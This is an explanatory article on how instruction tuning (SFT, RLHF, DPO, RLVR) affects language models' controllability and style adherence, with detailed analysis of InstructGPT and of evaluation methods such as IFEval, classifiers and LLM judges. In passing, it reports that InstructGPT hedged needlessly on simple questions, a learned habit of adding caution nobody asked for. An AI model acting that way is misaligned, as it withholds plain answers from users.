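# How Instruction Tuning Affects Controllability and Style Adherence in Language Models

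## What are instruction tuning, controllability and style constraints?

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, solely to predict the next token accurately. The result is called a base model. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a base model to carry out written requests, and it is why a chatbot answers when someone types a question. Some writers use the term only for the first, supervised part of that training. The broader sense also includes later stages, in which the model learns from feedback. It suits questions of style better because the models people use have usually gone through all of these stages. Post-training is a still broader term for all training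 after the base stage, including reinforcement learning on mathematics or code.

### What a base model does with a request

Given the request "Write a sad five-sentence story about the sea without the word blue," a base model continues the text as if it were the opening of a document. Sentences like this often appear in worksheets and lists of writing prompts, so a likely continuation is more exercises, such as "Write a funny six-sentence story about a mountain without the word high." That is a good prediction of the text, but it doesn't help someone who wanted a story.

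GPT-3, the base model that OpenAI released in 2020, behaved this way. The Decoder, a technology news site, published an example in which GPT-3 was prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It produced a list of similar prompts about gravity, relativity, the Big Bang and evolution. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model was trying to guess the pattern of "text on a random webpage".

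Even without instruction tuning, a model often contains the knowledge needed to answer a prompt. In the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gave the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, an instruction-tuned model, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

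A user steers a base model by writing a document whose natural continuation is the text they want. For example, a title and two finished sea stories, followed by the heading of a third, would probably get another story. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described this as coaxing the model with "carefully engineered text prompts". Instruction tuning changes how a model responds to a text by default. For the corpora in *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), researchers wanted models to continue existing texts. Base models did so from the raw text alone, while tuned models tended to analyse the text, summarise it or answer questions about it unless a prompt told them to continue it.

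### Four ways to tune a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the base model's training goal but changes the text. Developers collect requests and good answers to them, and the model learns to predict the answers. For the sea story, a training example would be the request followed by five sad sentences written by a person or another model. Special markers show the model where the user's request ends and the assistant's answer begins. Early recipes used around ten thousand examples, by Lambert's count, and Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them machine-written. SFT has a weakness for creative work, because there are countless good sad stories about the sea and the example shows the model only one.

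In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several whole answers to the same request. Developers use those comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer by predicting how much people would like it. The language model then writes new answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. This was the last step in making InstructGPT, OpenAI's tuned version of GPT-3. Lambert associates this stage above all with style, since raters can recognise a warm or well-judged answer without being able to write down a rule for it. But the reward model also learns the raters' other preferences. If they mildly prefer hopeful endings, the language model could learn to write them even for stories that were meant to be bleak.

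Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, learns from the same kind of comparison without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with larger adjustments for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO has the same underlying goal as RLHF, including the penalty for drift, so the raters' tastes shape the model in much the same way. In the paper's tests, on models of up to six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), DPO controlled the sentiment of the output better than RLHF with the usual algorithm.

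Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), where an answer received a fixed reward if it passed an automatic check and nothing if it failed. For the sea story, a program can count the sentences and search for "blue", but it can't tell whether the story is sad. Half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts in *Tulu 3* were mathematics problems, and the other half had constraints a program could check.

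Developers combine these methods. Tülu 3 went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. According to Lambert, by 2026 several laboratories were training specialist models and using them as teachers for a single final model, though recipes still varied a good deal. A comparison between a base model and its tuned version therefore measures the combined effect of several methods and rarely shows which one caused a given change.

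### Kinds of constraint

A constraint is a requirement the output must meet. Stylistic constraints concern manner, such as tone, mood, genre or an author's voice. Structural constraints concern form, such as length, number of paragraphs, layout or rhyme scheme. Lexical constraints require or forbid particular words. In *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, Ashok and Póczos (2024) tested stylistic constraints by asking for exciting stories, ironic stories and sensationalist news, and structural constraints by asking for things like exactly ten words, exactly two sentences or no pronouns. They grouped topic with style. The sea request contains all of these kinds of constraint.

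| Part of the request | Kind of constraint | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|---|
| "story" | stylistic (genre) | a reader |
| "sad" | stylistic (mood) | a reader |
| "about the sea" | topic, grouped with style | a reader; a search for "sea" is a rough substitute |
| "five-sentence" | structural | a program that counts sentences |
| "without the word blue" | lexical | a program that searches for the word |

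The last column also sorts constraints by whether they are verifiable, meaning that a short program can check them. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Controllable Generation under Diversified Instructions* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) drew a similar line between hard constraints, such as length and required or excluded keywords, and soft ones, such as sentiment and topic. It judged sentiment and topic with classifiers, which are models that sort texts into categories, instead of human readers, and counted a text as on topic if the classifier's score passed 0.5. More recent work often gives this role to an LLM judge, a language model that rates whether another model's output meets the requirement.

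The two classifications mostly line up, with exceptions. "End on a twist" is a structural demand, but only a reader can judge whether the twist is there. Reading difficulty belongs to manner, but a formula can estimate it from sentence and word length, as Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) did in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. Even the easy checks require decisions, such as whether "bluish" breaks the rule or whether a line of dialogue inside a longer sentence counts as its own sentence.

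### Adherence and controllability

Adherence is the share of the stated constraints that an output satisfies. A cheerful five-sentence story about the sea that avoids the word "blue" meets four of the five constraints in the table, or 80 per cent. High adherence is easy to mistake for controllability, which is how far, and how precisely, changing the request changes the intended property of the output and nothing else.

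A model that always writes cheerfully would have perfect adherence to an instruction to be cheerful, because the instruction matches what it would have written anyway. If a user asked for gloomy or only slightly cheerful prose, the model would write just as cheerfully, so the user has no control over its tone.

Ashok and Póczos had people rate continuations of short web texts for positive sentiment on a scale from 1 to 10. The base model Mistral, with no instruction about sentiment, scored 7.26. The instruction-tuned version, when asked for positive sentiment, scored 8.11, about level with the 8.04 of a human writer (the paper's first author). The instruction and the tuning together account for less than one point of the 8.11, which would look like strong control without the baseline for comparison.

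Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, included that baseline in their measurement. They recorded how a model answered yes-or-no questions about its character, such as whether it takes a haphazard approach to tasks. Then they added statements of principle to the prompt, pushing the model towards conscientiousness or away from it, and scored how far the answers moved in each direction. A model already at one extreme gets no credit for staying there. Many of the models they tested had skewed baselines and moved more readily one way than the other. The always-cheerful model would rightly fail this test, though the result doesn't transfer directly to fiction, because agreeing with a statement is very different from writing in character.

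A model can change a text in the requested direction and still not do what the user asked. If a user asks for a text that is harder to read and a little longer, the model may go too far or not far enough, which Chang and colleagues call miscalibration. It may also change something the user didn't mention, such as formality, which they call a side effect. A pass-or-fail check on reading difficulty would miss both problems. Chang and colleagues had models rewrite news articles, social media posts, novels and film synopses, and measured changes in reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change but still had side effects. On a scale where 0 means that all the change was in the requested direction and 1 means that none of it was, the best of the Llama models, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median of 0.718. Some of these side effects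 may occur because formal English tends to use longer words, which make it harder to read. But Chang and colleagues argue that each property can in principle change independently, and a skilled editor could presumably score below 0.718.

A model can also be controllable but adhere poorly to constraints. If it writes 60 words when asked for 50, 120 when asked for 100 and 240 when asked for 200, it fails every exact-length check, but the user still has a good deal of control over length and could correct for the error by asking for fewer words.

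### Default style and in-context steerability

A model's default style is how it writes when the request doesn't specify a style. Lambert illustrates it with the question of how to sleep better. An early language model might reply in one plain sentence about regular hours and caffeine, while a modern one produces headings, numbered steps and bullet points, even though the question doesn't mention layout. Defaults are useful because nobody wants to specify everything. But a model will satisfy any constraint that matches its default even if it ignores the instruction, so only requests that depart from the default provide much evidence of control.

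Some departures from a model's default style are hard to describe in an instruction. A writer might instead paste in three of her own sea stories, all flat in tone, slightly jokey and without a comforting ending, and ask for a fourth. The model then has to infer the style from the samples and use it in place of its default. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) call this ability in-context steerability. They distinguish it from the more familiar use of examples in a prompt, which is to draw out a skill the model already has, such as translation. Across three model families, they found that instruction tuning often weakened in-context steerability but left the ability to draw out existing skills with examples largely intact.

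That finding is in tension with the main achievement of tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 did. So tuning may make models better at following stated constraints while narrowing the range of styles a user can get from them. The central question about tuning and style is whether it does both, and how much of each.

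Evidence that tuning somewhat narrows a model's stylistic range is fairly easy to find. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four successive versions of one model (base, SFT, DPO and RLVR) continue the openings of published stories. The tuned versions wrote more evenly paced and emotionally neutral continuations that differed less in style from story to story. The base version saw only the raw text, while the tuned versions also saw an instruction, so the change from base to SFT mixes the effects of training and prompt. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the model that best matched human English texts overall was also a base model.

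By contrast, *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) reports no statistically significant rise in stylistic divergence across four pairs of base and tuned models, and concludes that tuning does not make the problem worse. However, the average divergence rose from 6.85 to 33.27. Most of that increase came from one very small model, and divergence fell in one of the four pairs. With so few pairs and such scattered values, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

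These comparisons don't measure what a model can write on request. A model might tell nearly the same sea story every time when left alone and still write fifty different ones to order, in which case it has lost variety but kept its controllability. The superficial alignment hypothesis predicts something like this. It holds that a model learns nearly everything before tuning, which then mostly selects the format it uses with people. Lambert rejects this as a general theory because reinforcement learning now improves reasoning substantially, but it could still be roughly right about prose style. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) offers some support. It trained tuned models to switch into a base model's manner for parts of a text, and human evaluators rated the results more creative than ordinary tuned output in 70.3 per cent of comparisons. The writer with her three comfortless sea stories may get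 a wider range from a better description or a few more samples, but only if tuning hasn't removed that range from the model.

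## What did training on human feedback change in GPT-3?

OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3 and described it in early 2022, so its error rates are no guide to current models. But Ouyang and colleagues published the training method in detail, including the coefficients, and compared the finished model with earlier stages of its training. Their results show what human feedback did for instruction following in general, though they include much less about style. Researchers later studied style in the related text-davinci models, but often got wrong how those models were trained.

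### Demonstrations and rankings

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labellers, to write and judge answers. The prompts came from the labellers and from customers trying an earlier version of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. In the set used for ranking, 45.6 per cent of customer prompts asked for open-ended text and 11.2 per cent for brainstorming. To illustrate a typical request, the researchers made up one for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home.

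In the first step, labellers wrote answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to predict those answers. The training set had about 13,000 prompts, and labellers wrote almost nine in ten of them. For the labellers' prompts, the median answer was 18 tokens long and three quarters were no longer than 41, so the training set had few answers as long as a story.

The SFT model went through this data 16 times. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting demonstrations it hadn't seen, but labellers rated its answers higher with further passes. How well a model predicts one person's exact words is evidently a poor measure of how much people will like its answers.

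The second step collected judgements of quality directly. Labellers saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them from best to worst. Each ranking yields a set of pairs, from 6 pairs for four answers to 36 for nine. OpenAI used these to train a reward model, a six-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 altered to produce a single score instead of text. Training minimised this loss:

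loss(θ) = −(1 / C(K, 2)) × E[ log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer that the labeller ranked higher in a pair, and y_l is the one ranked lower. r_θ(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y, and θ is the set of the model's adjustable numbers. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts the difference between two scores into the predicted probability that a labeller prefers y_w. E is the average over the comparisons in the dataset. K is the number of answers ranked for a prompt, and C(K, 2) = K(K − 1)/2 is the number of pairs they form. The minus sign makes the loss positive, because the logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative.

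Suppose a labeller ranks a bleak version of the sad sea story above one with a consoling ending. If the reward model scores them 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1, the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss for this pair is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss, which raises the bleak story's score relative to the other's.

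Dividing by the number of pairs stops a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. The team also processed all the pairs from a prompt together. When they shuffled pairs from different prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each answer appeared in several closely related comparisons.

A ranking doesn't record the reason for a preference. If labellers prefer a bleak story that also has shorter sentences, the reward model may learn to favour bleakness, short sentences or both. Labellers also disagreed fairly often, with two of them making the same choice only about 73 per cent of the time. The reward model predicted the choices of labellers outside its training group with 69.6 per cent accuracy. That is close to the rate at which labellers agreed with each other, so the model had little room to improve at predicting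 the average labeller's taste.

### The reinforcement learning objective

The third step is the reinforcement learning itself, which uses customers' prompts and no new human judgements. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the model, limiting how far each update can move it. The aim is to make this quantity as large as possible:

objective(φ) = E[ r_θ(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π_RL(x) ]

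Here φ denotes the parameters of the model being trained. π_RL(y | x) is the probability this model assigns to answer y given prompt x, and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability the supervised model assigns to the same answer. The first E is an average over customers' prompts and the answers the model writes to them. Inside it, r_θ is the score from the reward model, which is now fixed, and the term with β penalizes the model for drifting away from the supervised model. OpenAI set β to 0.02.

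A rough calculation shows that this penalty is weak. Suppose training makes every token of a 100-token story 10 per cent more probable than it was under the supervised model. The story becomes nearly 14,000 times as probable. The natural logarithm of that ratio is about 9.5, so the penalty is 0.02 × 9.5, or 0.19. The reward model predicts that a labeller would prefer an answer scoring 0.19 higher than another about 55 per cent of the time. A very slight preference can therefore outweigh the penalty for a large shift in what the model tends to write, which helps explain why this objective narrows the model's range of styles.

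Labellers' ratings were best with the penalty coefficient β at around 0.01 to 0.02. They were poor with no penalty (β = 0) and with a much stronger one (β = 2).

The optional final term rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well. Here x is a passage from GPT-3's original training text, the second E is an average over such passages, and γ, set to 27.8, is the term's weight. OpenAI added the term because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Raising β to a hundred times its usual value didn't restore the lost performance, but the extra term restored much of it. The term made little difference to labellers' preferences. InstructGPT normally refers to the models trained with this term, and PPO is the paper's name for the version with γ set to zero.

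The SFT model in the published comparisons was trained for 16 passes over the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning for InstructGPT started from a different supervised model, trained for two passes with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in. The difference between "SFT" and "InstructGPT" therefore reflects both the different supervised training and the reinforcement learning.

This training took far less computation than the original training. The largest supervised model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day), and the largest InstructGPT took 60, against 3,640 for GPT-3. OpenAI suggested that the process mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach with prompts. This is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis. The small amount of computation makes that explanation plausible for these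 models but doesn't prove it.

### What labellers preferred

Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 ± 3 per cent of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. They also preferred InstructGPT's answers when it had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, so for these prompts feedback improved the answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

Part of the gap arose because GPT-3 did not always treat a request as an instruction. When the researchers tried to correct this by putting a few-shot prefix (text with a few examples) before each request, InstructGPT's share of wins fell to 71 per cent, give or take 4 points. Two of them had each spent an hour looking for a good prefix, and they used the reward model to choose between their entries. This small amount of work on the prompt recovered some of the benefit of training, but far from all of it.

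The result doesn't seem to depend on who supplied the training data, since a separate group of labellers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. It also doesn't depend much on the prompts, which came from customers outside the training set. Most of these customers had written their prompts for an earlier version of InstructGPT, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but results were similar on prompts originally sent to GPT-3.

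I would be more careful about reading the 85 per cent as a result about creative writing.

The evaluation instructions asked labellers to favour clear language and to mark down long or rambling answers. In borderline cases, labellers were to choose the output they would rather get from a helpful customer assistant. That test is sensible for most business requests, but a story in a deliberately rambling voice could lose points for doing what the customer wanted. The labellers hadn't written the customers' prompts, so they also had to guess what the customers wanted.

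### Why FLAN and T0 did worse

OpenAI also tested a cheaper way to teach instruction following. FLAN and T0 are collections of existing language tasks, such as classification, question answering and summarisation, with a written instruction attached to each. OpenAI fine-tuned one copy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0. Labellers rated both models above plain GPT-3, about level with GPT-3 plus a good prefix, and below the SFT model, which was trained on only about 13,000 prompts. In direct comparisons, they preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 per cent of the time and to the T0 model 79 per cent.

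Ouyang and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that researchers design public datasets around tasks that a program can score easily, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up about 18 per cent of customers' use, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. The second is that it is hard for a public dataset to cover the range of things that real users type.

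Both explanations are plausible. More of the same data probably wouldn't have closed the gap, since the FLAN model's reward scores stopped improving after about 400,000 examples. But the test favoured InstructGPT, whose training prompts came from the same source as the test prompts. The comparison shows that tuning data should resemble the intended use. The published constraint results leave out FLAN and T0, so the comparison doesn't show which model followed constraints better.

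### The evidence on control

Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints more often than GPT-3. They measured this with a single yes-or-no question, asking labellers whether each output satisfied the constraint in the instruction. They concluded from this and other ratings that InstructGPT was easier to control.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" shows how often outputs from each training stage followed explicit constraints in a bar chart, without printing the values. The main chart's scale stops at 0.5, so even the best stage satisfied the constraint in at most roughly half of the rated outputs. That is hard to turn into a failure rate because only about a quarter of the training prompts contained an explicit constraint (other than a safety constraint), and the paper gives no such figure for the test prompts. If the test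 prompts were similar, the question didn't apply to most outputs, and the height of the bars depends on what labellers entered in those cases.

The main chart also pools the three model sizes, because there were too few ratings to separate them reliably. Labellers gave a single yes or no covering every kind of constraint, so they could not record that a story had the right number of sentences but the wrong mood. Their answers also don't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure, or following an instruction from default behaviour that happened to match it.

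Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to measuring controllability, although it was designed to test safety. Models completed the beginnings of sentences under three conditions: no instruction, an instruction to be polite and respectful, and an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. An automatic classifier then scored the completions for toxicity, with higher scores meaning more toxic text. The table gives the average scores for the largest models. The last column is the offensive score minus the respectful score, which shows how far the instruction moved the output.

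| Model (175 billion parameters) | No instruction | Respectful | Offensive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 | 0.052 |
| SFT | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 | 0.057 |
| PPO, without the pretraining term | 0.228 | 0.205 | 0.427 | 0.222 |
| InstructGPT | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 | 0.204 |

With no instruction, InstructGPT was about as toxic as GPT-3, but the instruction changed its toxicity about four times as much as it changed GPT-3's. Supervised training alone hardly increased this effect, so the gain seems to have come with the reinforcement learning stage, although the mismatch between the supervised versions makes this less certain. Most of the additional change was towards offensiveness, perhaps because the toxicity scores had little room to fall.

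The gain was much smaller at 1.3 billion parameters than at 175 billion, with a difference of 0.084 for InstructGPT and 0.039 for GPT-3 at the smaller size. Averaging over model sizes, as the constraint chart does, would hide this. Toxicity is only one property of text, and a fairly crude one, so the result may not carry over to irony or an author's voice.

The same instructions failed to control bias. In this test, the models chose between two sentences that differed in a detail such as a person's name, and the researchers measured how evenly each model split its probability between them. A score of 1 means no preference, and lower scores mean stronger preferences. On one dataset, CrowS-Pairs, the largest InstructGPT scored 0.413 with no instruction, 0.205 when told to be biased and 0.243 when told to be unbiased. Both instructions increased bias by similar amounts by this measure, so a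 user who tested only the first would have thought the model was easy to control. The researchers suggested that instructions made the model more certain of its choices in general.

InstructGPT could follow instructions in areas where it had little training data. Over 96 per cent of its data was in English, yet when asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece, it wrote the story in French. GPT-3 responded to the same prompt with three more story requests. The researchers chose this prompt to illustrate the point, and they noted that InstructGPT often answered in English when the instruction was in another language.

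"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reports that the model performed worse when an instruction contained several explicit constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. Some single constraints were also hard, such as summarising a text in a given number of sentences. These observations came from using the model and didn't include failure rates, so they can't show how quickly performance fell as constraints accumulated. About a quarter of the prompts had at least one constraint, so a lack of constraints in the training data is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

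Another failure was that InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it began by saying that nobody could predict the result accurately. The researchers suspected that this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the reward model had learned this preference. If so, training had extended a preference that made sense for some answers to others where no user had asked for it.

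### Which text-davinci models used RLHF?

In January 2022, OpenAI announced that InstructGPT was now the default on its API (the service through which other companies' software uses its models). A footnote explained that the deployed models were updated versions of those in the paper, trained on the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method". Many readers missed this and assumed that every InstructGPT model had gone through RLHF.

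According to a model index that OpenAI later published for researchers, OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 with a method called FeedME ("feedback made easy"). This is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on outputs from OpenAI's models that labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. Only text-davinci-003 used reinforcement learning with a reward model. A copy of OpenAI's model list in *openai models overview gpt 3 vs 4* (2023) also describes text-davinci-002 as trained with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

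FeedME uses human judgement, since labellers decide which outputs are good enough to copy. But the model learns only from those outputs. Training doesn't pair rejected answers with preferred ones, and no reward model scores what the model writes during training.

The models also had different starting points. A Microsoft moderator answering Machida's (2023) question, *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*, quoted the index's account of the GPT-3.5 series. It described code-davinci-002 as a base model, text-davinci-002 as an InstructGPT model built on it, and text-davinci-003 as an improvement on text-davinci-002.

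| Model | Starting point | Tuning method |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT in the 2022 paper | GPT-3 | supervised fine-tuning, then PPO with a reward model |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | an improvement on text-davinci-002 | PPO with a reward model |

A switch to RLHF therefore can't explain a difference between text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, because both used FeedME and the base model changed. Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 is closer to a test of reinforcement learning, but the training data may also have changed, since OpenAI generally used the best data available at the time, according to the index.

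The confusion affected research on style. *Update to mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrects its author's earlier belief that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. The author's earlier post was about mode collapse, in which a model mostly produces a few outputs when many would be suitable. The author regretted being so quick to "promote an attractive hypothesis to the status of decisive fact". If a model trained with FeedME showed mode collapse, reinforcement learning can't be the only cause. Likewise, the crowd ratings of text-davinci-002's stories are evidence about supervised fine-tuning on highly rated text, not about RLHF.

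## How is adherence to a constraint measured?

When OpenAI tested InstructGPT, labellers gave a single yes or no for all the constraints in a prompt. Most later tests check each constraint separately, using a program, a trained classifier, human raters or an LLM judge. Each method misses something. For example, human raters can notice that a story is sad but may well miscount its sentences.

### Program checks

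In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval, a test that uses only constraints a short program can check. They left out requests such as "write with a funny tone" because it is unclear what would count as meeting them. The 25 types of constraint cover required and forbidden words, how often a word or letter appears, the language of the answer, its length in words, sentences or paragraphs, layout features such as bullet points and titles, capital letters, commas, and how the answer ends.

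The researchers built each prompt by attaching one to three randomly chosen constraints to a basic task. They used a language model to find illogical combinations and reword the rest, then checked and edited every prompt by hand. The test has 541 prompts.

IFEval's strict score checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it, so it sometimes fails answers that a reader would accept. For example, if a prompt asks for an email ending with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks used for bolding may prevent the program from finding the phrase.

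The loose score checks eight versions of each answer and accepts the answer if any version passes. The versions come from three edits (deleting asterisks, deleting the first line and deleting the last line) in every combination, including no edits. Deleting the first line removes openings like "Sure, here it is:". If a model puts those four words on a line before a 98-word story and the limit is 100 words, the answer fails the strict check and passes the loose one, which seems right. But in prose a "line" is a whole paragraph, so a 130-word story with a 40-word first paragraph would also pass, because the remaining 90 words are within the limit. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this kind of error and treat the loose score as a supplement to the strict one.

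Both scores come in two forms. Accuracy per constraint is the share of all constraints that the model satisfied. Accuracy per prompt is the share of prompts in which it satisfied every constraint. Suppose three prompts have one, two and three constraints, and a model misses one constraint, in the last prompt. Its accuracy is 83 per cent per constraint (five out of six) and 67 per cent per prompt (two out of three). If it missed a second constraint in the same prompt, accuracy per constraint would fall to 67 per cent and accuracy per prompt would not change. If the second miss were in the two-constraint prompt instead, accuracy per constraint would still fall to 67 per cent, but accuracy per prompt would fall to 33 per cent. So two models with the same accuracy per constraint can differ a lot in accuracy per prompt.

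On IFEval in late 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.9 per cent per prompt and 83.6 per cent per constraint on the strict measure, and 79.3 and 85.4 per cent on the loose one. A claim that a model "scores 85 on IFEval" is hard to interpret unless it is clear which of the four figures is meant.

By 2026, the best scores were close to the maximum. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists strict per-prompt results for open models of 100 to 122 billion parameters: 95.4 per cent for Amazon's Rufus-Air, 93.4 for Qwen3.5, 91.3 for Nemotron-3-Super and 88.9 for GPT-OSS. The same four models score only 69 to 77 per cent on IFBench, a harder test of the same kind from the research institute Ai2.

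A score of 95.4 per cent on IFEval leaves about 25 failures in 541 prompts. The two-point gap between Rufus-Air and Qwen3.5 is 11 prompts, which could easily be chance if we treat the two scores as independent samples. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models are near its ceiling and their scores are statistically indistinguishable. They found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated. IFEval now looks close to saturation, though it can still separate a strong model from a weak one.

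A program check also tests very little of the answer beyond the constraint itself. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words. A short answer with the wrong name passes, and most models would presumably have stayed under the limit without being told. The evaluation in *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, handles the worst cases by giving zero to any answer that is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language, however many constraints it satisfies.

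Some constraints that seem checkable by a program can't be checked reliably, or at all. To check a request for ten titles of no more than eight words each, the program must identify which parts of the answer are titles before it can count them and their words.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from texts that people have labelled, for example as positive or negative, and it needs little enough compute to be used in very large tests. Chen and colleagues graded responses to 1,000 requests for particular sentiments and 1,000 for particular topics, using classifiers that were already popular on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

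The main weakness of classifiers is that they are usually trained on texts quite unlike the ones being tested. Ashok and Póczos point out that researchers often train sentiment classifiers on film reviews and then apply them to a model's continuations of news or chat. A classifier trained on reviews might learn that "disappointing" and "waste of time" are negative, but a sad story about a drowned fisherman contains neither phrase. A glowing review of a sad film also counts as positive, so the classifier may never have learned to recognise sadness.

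A classifier used to measure adherence can learn the wrong cue. *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (2023) discusses a toxicity classifier trained on internet forum posts. If the toxic posts in that collection tend to be ungrammatical, the classifier may treat bad grammar as a sign of toxicity. A language model's sentences are nearly always grammatical, so the classifier could miss the toxic ones.

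The proportion of toxic text can also differ between a classifier's training data and the text it is used to score. In the Jigsaw training set, on which most toxicity classifiers rely, fewer than 15 per cent of the comments are labelled toxic. A model responding to hostile prompts may produce toxic text much more often, and a classifier trained on mostly non-toxic comments may miss some of it.

Classifiers have particular trouble with degraded text because they must choose one of their labels even when none fits. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) reports that a standard attribute classifier gave such text a default label. If that label matches the requested one, the text is counted as meeting the constraint even if it is nonsense. As a check, the researchers had an LLM judge read 20 restaurant reviews from each of several control methods, all using a small version of GPT-2. For classifier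 inversion, a method that works backwards from a classifier, the judge found no fluent restaurant reviews. Nine outputs were loops or jumbles of words, and eleven were grammatical but about something else, such as city news.

Ashok and Póczos suggest training the classifier on the kind of text it will score. The model under test answers the prompts that the researchers intend to use, a language model labels the answers according to a description of the constraint, and the classifier is trained on the labelled answers. This removes most of the mismatch between the training text and the scored text. It also lets researchers study constraints for which nobody has collected labelled data, such as the style of a British rapper. But the classifier will copy the labelling model's mistakes. Ashok and Póczos also tried to collect more than one labelled dataset for each kind of constraint, so that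 researchers can steer a model with one classifier and score it with another. If the same classifier does both, a method can score well by exploiting that classifier's errors.

### Human ratings

People can judge irony, or whether an ending is a twist, without labelled examples. For most of their stylistic tasks, Ashok and Póczos showed crowd workers outputs for 50 prompts. Three workers rated each output from 1 to 10 on adherence to the constraint and on fluency, and the researchers averaged the three ratings for each. They also included easy examples with known acceptable answers, and rejected the work of anyone who got these wrong.

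Human rating is slow and expensive, and another group of raters may not give the same scores. Averaging the scores also hides disagreement. A mean of 6 could come from three ratings of 6, or from a 2, a 7 and a 9.

Human raters often disagree about style. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), annotators had an agreement ratio of 0.779 on content, 0.641 on style and 0.400 on usefulness. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports the average correlation between pairs of raters, where 1 means they ranked the outputs identically and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.387 for an image task with a target to compare against, 0.280 for outreach messages and 0.226 for invented acronyms.

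Raters sometimes disagree because they are careless, but much of their disagreement probably arises because a word like "sad" has no agreed boundary. Two attentive readers can disagree about whether a wistful story is sad enough. Better raters would not remove this disagreement, so a test of style should report how much its raters agreed.

### LLM judges with a checklist

An LLM judge can assess mood and tone, as a human rater can, at close to the cost of a classifier. Researchers usually break the request into a checklist and have the judge answer yes or no for each item. If the judge's answers are correct, the share of items marked yes measures the response's adherence.

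*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often judges are right. It contains 842 requests, with an average of 5.4 constraints each, and 6,011 answers from 16 models. All the answers to each request came from the same model, which reduces differences in general writing quality. Programs checked some constraints. For the rest, two annotators judged each answer independently, and a third person resolved disagreements.

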